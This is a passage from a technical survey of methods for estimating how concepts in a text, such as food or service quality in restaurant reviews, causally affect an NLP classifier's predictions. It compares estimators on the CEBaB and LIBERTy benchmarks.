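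Leakage is harder to define for concepts discovered without labels, because there is no agreed concept to compare the activation with. A practical substitute is to compare the activation with the concept's name. In XNNTab, an analyst could replace each entry's activation with a yes or no from its rule, refit the final weights and measure the F1 score again. Any drop would show how much the prediction depends on information that the rules leave out. On the census table, XNNTab's advantage over logistic regression is only 0.013, so a drop of that size would mean that the rules predict no better than logistic regression.

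## Estimating the effect of a concept in a text

Suppose a restaurant wants to know how much a rude waiter lowers the rating a network predicts from a review. Diners who complain about the waiter often complain about the food too, so comparing reviews with and without the complaint about the waiter would mix the two effects. The ideal comparison is with the counterfactual text, the review the same diner would have written about the same evening if the waiter had been friendly. That review was never written, so every estimate relies on a substitute.

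### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, start from the process that produces an input. They worked with images, but their equations also fit texts:

$$(C_0,\dots,C_k)=h(\varepsilon_C),\qquad X=g(C_0,\dots,C_k,\varepsilon_X).$$

Each $C$ is a concept, such as "good food" or "good service", and equals 1 if present and 0 if absent. The function $h$ derives the concepts from background circumstances $\varepsilon_C$, such as how well the restaurant is run. The function $g$ produces the text $X$ from the concepts and $\varepsilon_X$, which covers everything else that shapes the wording, such as the diner's style.

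Write $do(C_0=1)$ for an intervention that makes the food good whatever the circumstances and leaves the rest of the process alone. The causal concept effect of good food on a model $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0,f)=\mathbb E_g\big[f(X)\mid do(C_0=1)\big]-\mathbb E_g\big[f(X)\mid do(C_0=0)\big],$$

where each $\mathbb E_g$ is an average over the texts that the process would produce under that intervention. The effect therefore depends on the source of the texts as well as on the model. A network that responds only to the word "delicious" will show a larger effect among diners who use the word often. Goyal and colleagues also assume that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which may fail when concepts exclude one another.

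Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define a version for a single text. Let $u$ be the state of affairs behind the review and $x_u$ the review itself. The individual effect of changing concept $C$ to the value $c'$ is

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}(x_u,c')=\mathbb E_g\big[f(X)\mid do(C=c',\,U=u)\big]-f(x_u).$$

One of their toy reviews praises the lobster and the decor but calls the waiter rude. If a model predicts 4 stars for it and 5 stars for the same review with a friendly waiter, the individual effect is 1 star. Their models output a probability for each possible rating, so in practice the effect is a list of differences, one per rating.

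### Why a difference of averages misleads

Let a model score a review 2 for good food plus 1 for good service. The effect of good food is then exactly 2. Suppose the service is good in 80% of the reviews with good food and in 30% of the rest. The average scores of the two groups differ by

$$(2+0.8)-(0+0.3)=2.5 .$$

The extra 0.5 comes from service, and collecting more reviews would not remove it. If the model ignored food, the averages would still differ by 0.5. If good food lowered the score by 0.3, it would appear to raise the score by 0.2, so even the sign of the estimate would be wrong.

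Confounding occurs when a shared cause, such as a competent manager, makes two concepts occur together and the effect of one is counted as the effect of the other. In Goyal and colleagues' example of red and green lines, 90% of the lines with the same orientation shared a colour. The TCAV score for colour was 1.0, but swapping the colours did not change the network's predictions, so the causal effect of colour was zero.

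### Estimates from labelled texts

The simplest estimator is the difference of averages. It needs only the model's outputs and a label for one concept, and it gives the same estimate for every review. It is correct when nothing else that affects the model's output differs between the groups, as in a randomised experiment.

Abraham and colleagues also use a real review as a stand-in for the missing one. For the review with the rude waiter, they look for another that praises the food, the decor and the service and does not mention noise. The estimated effect is the model's output for the stand-in minus its output for the original. Matching reviews this way requires labels for all the concepts, which they predict with separate classifiers. A shortage of candidates is a practical problem, since four concepts with three values each (positive, negative and unknown) allow 81 combinations, and some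 may not occur.

The stand-in comes from another diner, so it also differs in length, style and dishes. If these differences are unrelated to the concepts, they tend to cancel out over many reviews, and the estimated average effect is accurate. The estimate for a single review can still be far off, because its effect is defined for one diner and one evening.

A regression on concept labels avoids searching for a stand-in. The analyst fits a simple surrogate to the network's output, such as

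$$\hat y=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{food}+\beta_2\,\text{service},$$

then changes one label and takes the difference between the two predictions. In the example above, the regression recovers $\beta_1=2$ and $\beta_2=1$, because it compares reviews with equally good service. Abraham and colleagues use logistic regression and call the method S-Learner. Like the stand-in, it needs labels for every concept that could act as a confounder. If the analyst leaves out decor, and good decor tends to go with good food, some of its effect ends up in $\beta_1$. A simple regression also misses interactions. If the network lowers its rating for rude service only when the food is bad, a formula without a product term will spread that penalty over all reviews.

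### Estimates from activations

Other methods need access to the network's internals. TCAV can estimate the effect of a small step, but not of a switch from bad to good service. ConceptSHAP divides credit among a set of concepts. It treats them as players in a cooperative game and averages what each one adds to every possible group of the others, as Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) explain in *LIBERTy*. Suppose a network's accuracy is 50% without any concept information, 80% with food alone, 70% with service alone and 90% with both. Food adds 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 25 points, and the same calculation gives service 15.

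The concepts must together be nearly sufficient for the prediction. Otherwise, there is too little accuracy to divide among them. A concept's credit also doesn't measure its causal effect. For example, food can receive credit because it helps predict the service, even if the network ignores food.

A different approach is to erase the concept from the activations and observe how the output changes. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, do this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict the concept from activations $a$, scale its weights to a vector $w$ of length 1, and remove the part of $a$ that lies along $w$:

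$$a'=a-(w\cdot a)\,w .$$

For $a=(3,1)$ and $w=(0.6,0.8)$, the dot product is 2.6, and removing the component of $a$ along $w$ leaves $(1.44,-1.08)$. After this projection, the old classifier's dot product is zero for every text. But a new classifier may find the concept along another direction, so the analyst trains one on the projected activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer. To estimate the concept's effect, the analyst feeds the projected activations to the rest of the original network and subtracts the original output from the new one.

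INLP can leave some information about a concept in a representation. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on word embeddings from which a linear classifier could tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. The remaining information is harmless at the last layer, where only a weighted sum follows, but the rest of the network could still use it if INLP is applied at an earlier layer.

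It can also remove too much when concepts are correlated. Suppose a layer has one activation for good food and one for good service, and the score is again 2 for food plus 1 for service. Half of the reviews have good food. The first round might remove the food activation exactly. But the service activation still predicts whether the food is good with 75% accuracy, so the second round removes it too. The score of a review with good food and good service then falls from 3 to 0, although removing food alone should lower it by only 2.

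*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaces INLP's many rounds with one projection along the difference between the two groups' averages. This hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds do and disturbs the similarities between other words less. It would not help in the restaurant example, where the difference in averages, (1, 0.5), is parallel to the score's weights, (2, 1), so a single projection also removes the entire score. *Shielded Representations* (2023) instead criticises INLP for shrinking the activations in each round, which would reduce them to zero after enough rounds. Its alternative uses the gradients of a nonlinear classifier.

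In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) retrain the network so that it forgets the concept. Their main example is a news commentary about Donald Trump, where a sentiment classifier might respond to the politician or to the adjectives. Deleting his name is not enough, because the rest of the article probably still reveals who it is about. Writing the same article about a different politician was very hard for the language models of the time, so Feder and colleagues change the network's representation instead of the text.

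They further train a second copy of the language model on two extra tasks. One part tries to predict the politician from the representation, and the copy learns to make this prediction fail. Another part predicts a control concept, such as the adjectives, and the copy learns to keep this prediction accurate. They then train a new classifier on the copy and subtract the original classifier's output from the new one's.

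The control concept is meant to prevent the kind of loss INLP caused in the restaurant example. But the two tasks conflict when the concepts are correlated. If a representation still shows perfectly whether the service was good, a guess about the food based on it can be right 75% of the time, so training has to compromise. The method also requires retraining the network for each concept, and part of the difference in outputs may come from the retraining itself. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) also trains a second model, but to imitate the original model's outputs on both real texts and approximate counterfactuals.

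### Rewriting and matching

Language models can now write the missing review. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, tell a language model which concept to change and which ones to leave alone. With $K$ rewrites $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_K$ of a text $x$, the estimate is

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(\tilde x_i)-f(x).$$

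This method needs access only to the network's outputs, but it assumes that the rewriter changes the intended concept and nothing else. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to redraw images with a different concept value, and warned that such a model might add cars whenever it adds bicycles, because the two often appear together. Similarly, a language model that adds a friendly waiter to a review might make the whole review more cheerful. Averaging several rewrites reduces random errors but not consistent ones like this.

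Gat and colleagues prove that approximate counterfactuals rank the average effects of concepts correctly, while any method that uses only the texts, the model's outputs and the labels of the concept in question can give wrong results when there is a hidden confounder. Their proof defines an approximate counterfactual as one whose error in the model's output averages zero, but it does not show that a language model's rewrites meet that condition.

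To avoid rewriting every new text, they also train an encoder to find existing reviews that can be used in place of the rewrites. Training teaches the encoder to order texts by how similar their embeddings are to the original's. For the review with the rude waiter, the intended order is as follows.

| Text to compare with the original | Food | Service | Decor | Intended similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
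| A rewrite with a friendly waiter | Good | Good | Good | Highest |
| Another diner's review with the same opinions as that rewrite | Good | Good | Good | High |
| A rewrite that drops the decor and keeps the rude waiter | Good | Bad | Not mentioned | Low |
| A review with different opinions | Bad | Not mentioned | Bad | Lowest |

Training compares these kinds of text in pairs. If $s_+$ is the original's similarity to a text that should be closer and $s_-$ its similarity to one that should be further away, the loss for one such comparison is

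$$-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+e^{s_-/\tau}} .$$

Gat and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.1. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 then give a loss of 0.13, while equal similarities give 0.69, so training widens the gap between the two similarities. The four kinds of text form six pairs, which together determine the full order. A language model generates the rewritten texts for training, but after training the method only has to find the most similar candidate with the desired value of the concept.

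Matching 100 reviews took 0.27 seconds, while ChatGPT needed 245 to 252 seconds to rewrite each of them once. Gat and colleagues describe matching as 1,000 times faster. For a single review, matching took 0.03 seconds and rewriting took about 2.5, a ratio of about 80. The ratio for 100 reviews is higher partly because of how they ran the test. ChatGPT took 100 times as long for 100 reviews as for one, which suggests that it handled them one after another, while the encoder processed them together. Rewrites can also be reused because they do not depend on the network under study, so an analyst comparing ten networks on the same reviews needs to generate them only once.

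The methods differ in what they require and in whether they can estimate a full reversal, such as from bad to good service.

| Estimator | Access to the network | Labels for the text to explain | Can estimate a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Outputs | The concept | Yes |
| Similar real text | Outputs | All concepts | Yes |
| Regression on labels | Outputs | All concepts | Yes |
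| ConceptSHAP | Weights | None | No |
| INLP | Weights | None | No |
| CausaLM | Retraining | None | No |
| Rewriting | Outputs | The concept | Yes |
| Learned matching | Outputs | The concept | Yes |

### What should stay fixed

In the restaurant example, the answer of 2 is correct only if food and service go together because of a shared cause. If good food itself improves the service, perhaps because the waiters have fewer complaints to deal with, then making the food good would also raise the share of reviews with good service from 30% to 80%, which adds 0.5 to the average score. The total effect of good food would then be 2.5, the same as the difference of averages that was wrong before. The reviews and the model are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from this data, however much we collect, which answer is right.

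The analyst therefore has to supply a causal graph, as with Moreira and colleagues' fraud surrogate. A mediator is a concept that lies on a path from the changed concept to the text. The analyst holds mediators fixed to estimate the direct effect but lets them respond to the change to estimate the total effect, and holds common causes fixed in both cases. Matching reviews on their star ratings would be a mistake, because the rating is a common effect of food and service. A four-star review with bad food probably praises something else, so the comparison would make bad food look less harmful than it is.

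The CVs that Toker and colleagues generated for a test of explanation methods show how the two effects separate. In their graph, age influences education, and both influence work experience. Education has four levels, from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate. Work experience has three, from 0 for 2–5 years to 2 for 11–25 years, and follows the rule

$$W=\mathrm{round}(0.5\,A+0.3\,E+\varepsilon_W),$$

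limited to the range from 0 to 2. Here $A$ is the age group, $E$ is education and $\varepsilon_W$ is random variation between people.

Suppose a candidate is in the middle age group ($A=1$), with a high-school education and $\varepsilon_W=0.2$. The rule gives 0.7, which rounds to level 1, or 6–10 years of experience. To find out what would have happened with a doctorate, Toker and colleagues keep the age and the random term, set $E$ to 3 and recompute everything that depends on education. The rule now gives 1.6, so the candidate moves up to level 2. The researchers then have GPT-4o write the new CV with the same personal details and narrative outline. They also turn off the random choice of words, since it would add differences that education did not cause. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* solves the same problem by treating the language model as a set of causal equations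 and reusing its random draws.

Suppose a hiring model adds 0.3 to a candidate's score for each level of education and 0.3 for each level of experience. The doctorate raises education by three levels, so its direct effect is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. The total effect also includes the extra level of experience, so it is 1.2. (In the full graph, education also affects socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates.) But a real doctorate takes years, and at a given age it might well reduce work experience. If it reduced experience by one level, the total effect would be 0.6. An employer explaining a real hiring model would need a realistic graph, although Toker and colleagues don't need one for their test.

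Which effect is more useful depends on the question. In their graph, gender influences a candidate's quality only through education and what follows from it. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model reacts to the word "she" needs the direct effect, which holds education and experience fixed. The total effect would also include any disadvantage women faced before they applied.

Stand-ins and regressions that hold every other label fixed give direct effects, so an analyst who wants a total effect must leave the mediators out of the labels held fixed. When a language model rewrites the text, the analyst specifies the type of effect in the prompt. Gat and colleagues used a patient's message about a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, where the cough can cause the sore throat. For the direct effect, they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other two symptoms. For the total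 effect, they told it to keep only the loss of taste and mentioned that the cough could affect the throat. One of the resulting messages left the sore throat almost as painful as before, and another made it clearly milder. Either could happen to a real patient, but nothing ensures that GPT-4 produces the two outcomes in realistic proportions. Gat and colleagues suggest weighting the rewrites to correct for this.

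The wording of a prompt can easily make it unclear whether the result is a direct effect. Toker and colleagues describe one of their prompts as fixing all the other concepts, which would give a direct effect. But the prompt lists those concepts with a note that some may need adjusting to keep the CV consistent.

### Erasing and reversing

INLP and CausaLM estimate what happens when a text no longer expresses a concept. For the review with the rude waiter, this means leaving the waiter out rather than making the waiter friendly. Abraham and colleagues measured both changes with edited reviews and a BERT network that predicts stars. Removing a complaint about the food raised the predicted rating by 1.00 star on average, and turning the complaint into praise raised the rating by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.89 and 1.42. Even a perfect erasure method would therefore give about half the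 effect of a reversal for food and nearly two-thirds for service, so no single factor converts the effect of erasure into that of reversal.

Some concepts have no natural absent value. Toker and colleagues use erasure only for symptoms, which a patient can lack. They consider it ill-defined for a change between two values such as "female" and "male". A CV can omit the candidate's gender, but a model may treat that CV differently from both a woman's and a man's. Suppose a hiring model gives a candidate 0.4 as a woman, 0.4 as a man and 0.5 when the CV does not reveal the gender. Erasing gender changes the score by 0.1, although switching it changes nothing. If the scores were 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, erasing gender from a woman's CV would change nothing, even though the model scores men 0.2 lower. Shifting activations from one group's average to the other's, as Avitan and colleagues did with biographies,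 is closer to switching the value, but it also shifts whatever else differs between the groups.

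## How well the estimates match known effects

Different estimators can give different answers for the same review, and without the counterfactual text it is hard to tell which is right. As a substitute for that text, the CEBaB and LIBERTy collections provide pairs of texts that differ in one concept. A researcher runs the network on both texts and subtracts one output from the other to measure the network's actual response to the change. The explanation method receives only the first text and the requested change, such as "service from negative to positive", and must predict that response.

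### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Online workers edited the reviews to change what they said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, and were told to leave the rest unchanged. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the concepts in each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

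The researchers trained networks to predict star ratings from 1,755 texts. Each text came from a different original review, so the networks could not learn a concept's effect by comparing a review with its edited versions.

Write $y$ for the network's actual response, a list of five changes in probability (one per star rating), and $m$ for the response that an explanation predicts. Abraham and colleagues measure the gap in three ways:

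$$\lVert y-m\rVert,\qquad 1-\frac{y\cdot m}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert},\qquad \big|\,\lVert y\rVert-\lVert m\rVert\,\big| .$$

Three distances compare the predicted effect with the real one. The L2 distance depends on both the direction and the size of the effect, the cosine distance only on direction, and the norm difference only on size. An explanation that predicts exactly half of the real effect has a cosine distance of 0. One that predicts the exact opposite has a cosine distance of 2 and a norm difference of 0. A method's error is its average distance over all pairs.

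The table compares the average change in stars for a BERT network and for human raters on the same pairs.

| Concept | Complaint to praise: BERT | Human ratings | Complaint to no mention: BERT | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. That seems fair for food and noise, but BERT appears to overestimate the effect of service by almost half. Part of this gap may come from averaging over different reviews. In the human ratings, removing a complaint about service raises the rating by an average of 0.91 stars, and adding praise to a review that didn't mention service raises it by 0.53. These add up to 1.44, which is close to BERT's figure, but changing a complaint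 directly to praise raises the rating by only 0.98 on average. The first two averages would add up to the third if all three came from the same reviews.

A faithful explanation of BERT should report 1.42 in any case, because it has to describe the network and not the diners.

### A simple baseline does well

Abraham and colleagues tested seven estimators on four networks. These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better:

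| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real text | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Regression on labels | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Difference of averages | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The similar real text, a review by another diner with the desired opinions, was meant only as a baseline. It had the smallest error in size and beat nearly every method on direction, tying with INLP. Regression did better on L2 for all four networks. The researchers take the baseline's performance as a sign that the field needs better methods.

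An even simpler baseline would be to always predict no change. Its L2 distance and norm difference would both equal the average length of the real effect. TCAV's L2 distance and norm difference are almost the same and its direction is no better than random, as one would expect if its predicted effects were tiny. In that case its scores are close to the average length of the real effect, which is then probably about 0.8, and predicting no change would do about as well on L2 as using a similar real text as a stand-in. The stand-in's unrelated differences add random error, which averaging over several stand-ins reduces. When Gat and colleagues used up to ten stand-ins per review instead of one, the L2 error for BERT fell from 0.81 to 0.68.

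The way the researchers fitted the CAVs also put TCAV at a disadvantage. The positive examples mentioned a concept, favourably or not, and the negative examples did not. A CAV for food therefore pointed towards "mentions the food", which doesn't show whether a change should raise or lower the rating. A CAV that separated praise from complaints might have done better.

### Unequal information

The comparison was uneven because the stand-in and the regression used both the labels for all four concepts and the requested new value, while INLP, CausaLM, TCAV and ConceptSHAP used neither.

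For a review that criticises the food, INLP must therefore produce the same estimate for removing the criticism and for reversing it. The best single estimate, 1.45 stars, differs from each of BERT's two average responses by 0.45. The direction of the effect is easier to estimate, because both changes raise the rating and the text already shows that the diner disliked the food. The text lacks the information needed to determine the direction only when it doesn't mention the food.

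The ranking is informative for an analyst who has good labels for every concept, but comparing the last four methods with one another would be more useful to someone without labels. A test limited to removing concepts would also be a fairer way to evaluate INLP and CausaLM, which estimate only the effects of removal.

*MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) examines what happens when some concepts have no labels. For BERT, the L2 error of the paper's regression baseline was 1.10 with one concept unlabelled and 1.29 with two. The paper's method adds "pseudo-concepts", combinations of the network's activations that have no linear relation to the labelled concepts. This lowered the errors to 0.99 and 1.02.

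Gao and Chen credit the pseudo-concepts with reducing the bias from missing concepts. This is doubtful, because adding such columns to an ordinary least-squares regression leaves the existing coefficients unchanged. The gain may instead come from how they calculate effects. They subtract the network's real output from the surrogate's prediction for the changed labels, so any error in the surrogate's fit becomes part of the estimated effect. Pseudo-concepts reduce that error by improving the fit. Abraham and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting one surrogate prediction from another.

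### Learning from the edits

None of the methods in the original comparison learned from human edits, but the imitating network in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* can. When trained on pairs of separate real reviews, it had an L2 error of 0.63 for BERT, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Training it on human edits instead reduced the error to 0.45, even though there were fewer of these pairs (19,684, compared with 74,574).

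In the same paper, GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrote reviews after seeing a few example pairs. For one network, the L2 error was 0.76 when the example pairs were separate real reviews and 0.49 when they were human edits. The task was the same in both cases, so much of the improvement probably came from imitating how the workers edit.

Gat and colleagues later compared rewriting and matching across five networks. The errors below are averages over all three distances, with one rewrite or match per review.

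| Source of the comparison text | Error |
|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, given a few examples | 0.30 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 |
| Real review with matching concept labels | 0.58 |
| Random review with the new value of the changed concept | 0.66 |

Rewriting performed much better than the alternatives, although a rewrite can change more than the intended concept. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) adds a check in which the language model relabels each rewrite to see whether the intended concept changed and the others stayed the same. The model may miss unintended changes that it tends to make, so a separate labeller would be safer.

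*Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) uses CEBaB to measure how strongly models respond to changes in their concepts, and treats a larger response as better. A large response shows that a model uses its concepts, but not that an explanation has estimated their effects correctly.

### Texts generated from known equations

LIBERTy, which Toker and colleagues released in January 2026, replaces human edits with texts that GPT-4o wrote from known equations. It contains interviews with nurses and posts to a medical forum, as well as the CVs described earlier.

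For the interviews, a network predicts whether the nurse will experience workplace violence, and for the posts, it distinguishes migraine, sinusitis and influenza. The texts average 311 to 351 words, and each dataset has 932 to 1,317 test pairs. Toker and colleagues explained three smaller models trained on the generated texts (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and two language models given only instructions (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o).

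One evaluation reports the average of CEBaB's three distances and adds a measure called order-faithfulness. The measure uses Gat and colleagues' earlier idea that if an explanation ranks one concept's effect above another's, the first concept's real effect should also be larger. It can therefore compare methods whose scores have different scales.

Suppose a doctorate raises a candidate's probability of being rated "outstanding" by 0.30 and volunteering raises it by 0.10. An explanation that estimates these effects as 0.90 and 0.20 puts them in the right order, but both estimates are too high. Estimates of 0.12 and 0.15 would be closer to the true values but in the wrong order.

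Toker and colleagues make this comparison for every possible output. Suppose the real effects on "weak", "qualified" and "outstanding" are (−0.20, −0.10, 0.30) for the doctorate and (−0.05, −0.05, 0.10) for volunteering, so the differences are (−0.15, −0.05, 0.20). If the explanation's differences are (−0.10, 0.02, 0.08), two of the three signs agree, and the score is 0.67. Guessing would score about 0.5. The measure ignores the size of the difference, so putting two almost equal effects in the wrong order lowers the score as much as ranking a tiny effect above a large one.

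### Matching overtakes rewriting

The first two columns of numbers below are averages over all five models and three datasets, except for erasure, which the researchers tested only on the medical posts and the three trained models. Each matching method averages over three texts.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Order for DeBERTa-v3 | Order for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
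| Matching on concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Matching, encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Erasure | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | – |

The best method searches for similar texts using an encoder trained to predict the same answer as the explained model. It still gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, and its lead over other methods varies. The encoder is a DeBERTa network, and the method does best at explaining DeBERTa-v3, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.34 for the runner-up. For GPT-4o, the errors are 0.48 and 0.52. For Llama-3.1 on the nurse interviews, the encoder without task training did slightly better.

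The same idea did no better than random matching on CEBaB. Gat and colleagues trained a sentence encoder to predict star ratings and used it for matching, but the average error was 0.66, the same as for a random match. This may be because the encoder places reviews with the same rating close together. The nearest match then tends to have the same rating as the original, which makes the estimated effect too small. It is unclear why this did not happen on LIBERTy, so it would be risky to assume that the method will perform best on a new dataset.

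Rewriting scored about as well as guessing, but far worse for Llama-3.1 on the medical posts, where its order-faithfulness was 0.10. This may be because many rewrites left the model's output unchanged, and a predicted tie counts as a disagreement when the real effects differ. The researchers also used a prompt that allows mediators to change, although a prompt listing all the other concepts did better in their own test on CVs, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57. The better prompt would not have closed the gap, because the best matching method had an error of about 0.28 for the same models and texts.

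Toker and colleagues also ranked the concepts by their average effect over a whole dataset. The best matching method ordered 78% to 88% of concept pairs correctly. ConceptSHAP ordered 33% to 45% correctly, which is worse than guessing, although each ranking has only 21 or 28 pairs.

### Responses to race, gender and age

The generated pairs also show how strongly a model responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the output probabilities and average the sums over texts. They calculate the effect built into the equations in a similar way.

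| Concept | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 | Trained models | Planted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVs: race | 0.417 | 0.374 | 0.522–0.742 | 0.636 |
| CVs: gender | 0.208 | 0.283 | 0.361–0.432 | 0.369 |
| CVs: age | 0.355 | 0.397 | 0.503–0.613 | 0.913 |
| CVs: certificates | 0.227 | 0.329 | 0.425–0.732 | 0.599 |
| Interviews: race | 0.724 | 0.224 | 0.350–0.691 | 0.484 |
| Interviews: gender | 0.594 | 0.227 | 0.743–1.314 | 1.271 |
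| Interviews: age | 0.300 | 0.226 | 0.512–1.045 | 1.154 |
| Interviews: nursing licence | 0.279 | 0.211 | 0.452–0.656 | 0.572 |

The researchers conclude that proprietary language models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. The evidence for this explanation is weak. GPT-4o was the only proprietary model in the study, and both it and Llama-3.1 also respond weakly to certificates and nursing licences, which nobody would train a model to ignore. Neither model saw the training texts, so neither could have learned the planted effects.

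In the interviews, GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than any other model did. It may have been following its instructions, which stated that race, gender and age are linked to the risk of violence.

### Human edits or exact counterfactuals

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB tests how well a method imitates human editing, not how well it estimates causal effects. The GPT-3 result supports part of this claim, but the claim goes too far, because the edited reviews still show how the network actually responds to texts that several readers labelled as different in the intended way.

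The bigger problem is that some edits change more than one thing. One pair in CEBaB is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". By majority label, the ambiance changes from negative to not mentioned, which adds 0.91 stars on average. In this pair the rating rises from one star to five, because the diner's whole verdict has changed. Different workers may also make the same change differently. CEBaB has 176 cases in which two edits of one review have the same goal, and in most of them the two ratings differ by at most one star.

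LIBERTy's counterfactuals are exact in the sense that they follow from its equations and from GPT-4o's fixed way of choosing words. But a small change in the instructions can change how GPT-4o phrases unrelated sentences, and any effect of that wording counts as part of the concept's effect. The concepts are also not always visible in the texts, since readers found 94% of the intended values overall but only 85% in the CVs.

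In both collections, the origin of the texts can favour one method. Language models edit much as people do, which helps rewriting on CEBaB, where people wrote the counterfactuals. On LIBERTy, GPT-4o wrote both the correct counterfactuals and the texts available for matching, which helps matching. The two collections also differ in how they define the correct effect. LIBERTy uses total effects, whereas a stand-in that matches the original text on every other concept estimates a direct effect, so even a perfect match can score poorly.

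### Planting concepts in a table

It is unclear whether a comparable benchmark exists for tables, but LIBERTy's approach would be easier to apply there because no language model has to generate text. Suppose an artificial table sets income, in thousands, to $20+10E+u$, where $E$ is the level of education and $u$ varies between people. Someone with $E=1$ and $u=5$ earns 35, and would earn 45 with $E=2$ and the same $u$. If a loan model's score is 0.02 × income + 0.1 × $E$, the exact total effect of raising $E$ from 1 to 2 is 0.02 × 10 + 0.1 = 0.3.

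Pendyala and Choi checked TCAV scores directly against the rule they had planted in their artificial table. This works only if the network has learned that rule. For example, if a bank's training data include no customers with both rent and a mortgage, a network may learn "either" instead of the planted "either but not both". The check would then reject a correct explanation of the network and accept one that repeated the planted rule.

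LIBERTy shows that relatively accurate models can still respond too weakly to a concept. On the nurse interviews, DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen-2.5 were almost equally accurate, at 73.8% and 73.4%. The planted effect of the nurse's department was 1.232. Qwen-2.5's response was close to that, at 1.308, but DeBERTa-v3's was only 0.595. On the CVs, T5 was the most accurate of the trained models, but its response to work experience was 0.168, compared with a planted effect of 0.866.

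Toker and colleagues avoid this problem in their main test by comparing explanations with each model's actual response rather than with the planted effect. The same method would work for tables. The analyst would use the equations only to create pairs of rows, then run the network on both rows to get the correct answer.

When a concept combines several columns, the equations must also specify which column changes with it. For example, a home with two bedrooms and four occupants has 0.5 bedrooms per person. If the equations calculate bedrooms from the ratio and the number of occupants, raising the ratio to 1 adds two bedrooms. If they calculate occupants from the ratio and the number of bedrooms, the same change removes two people. A network that uses only the number of bedrooms would respond only to the first change. A benchmark with only one kind of pair could therefore make the network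 appear to use the ratio or appear not to rely on bedrooms.

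## Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

CEBaB and LIBERTy test faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the model's actual response to a change. Usefulness to the reader is a separate question. Someone who has seen a useful explanation should predict the model's outputs better than someone who has not, a property researchers call simulatability.

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$ and $\Psi(x)$ for a reader's guess at that output. Over $n$ inputs, the reader's score is

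$$\frac1n\,\big|\{i : \Psi(x_i)=f(x_i)\}\big| ,$$

and the benefit of the explanation is the difference between this score and the score without it.

An explanation can help someone predict a model without being faithful to it. Suppose a bank's network refuses everyone who earns less than \$30,000 and ignores age. Of 100 applicants, 40 are under 25, and 36 of them earn less than \$30,000, compared with only 6 of the 60 older applicants. Someone who believes that the network refuses applicants under 25 will be right about 36 refusals and 54 approvals, or 90 applicants in all. Always guessing "approved" would be right for 58. The explanation is false, but it is also plausible, since young people have short credit histories. A full list of the network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no reader could use it to predict the network's decisions.

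Changing an input can expose the false explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, predicting the model's output for an input, from counterfactual simulation, predicting how the output will respond when an input is changed, after seeing the original output. If the bank changes a refused applicant's age from 24 to 40 and leaves their income at \$20,000, a reader who believes the false explanation will wrongly predict an approval. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares explanations of models for tabular data, users do the reverse by finding a change to one column that alters the prediction.

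### Language models in place of users

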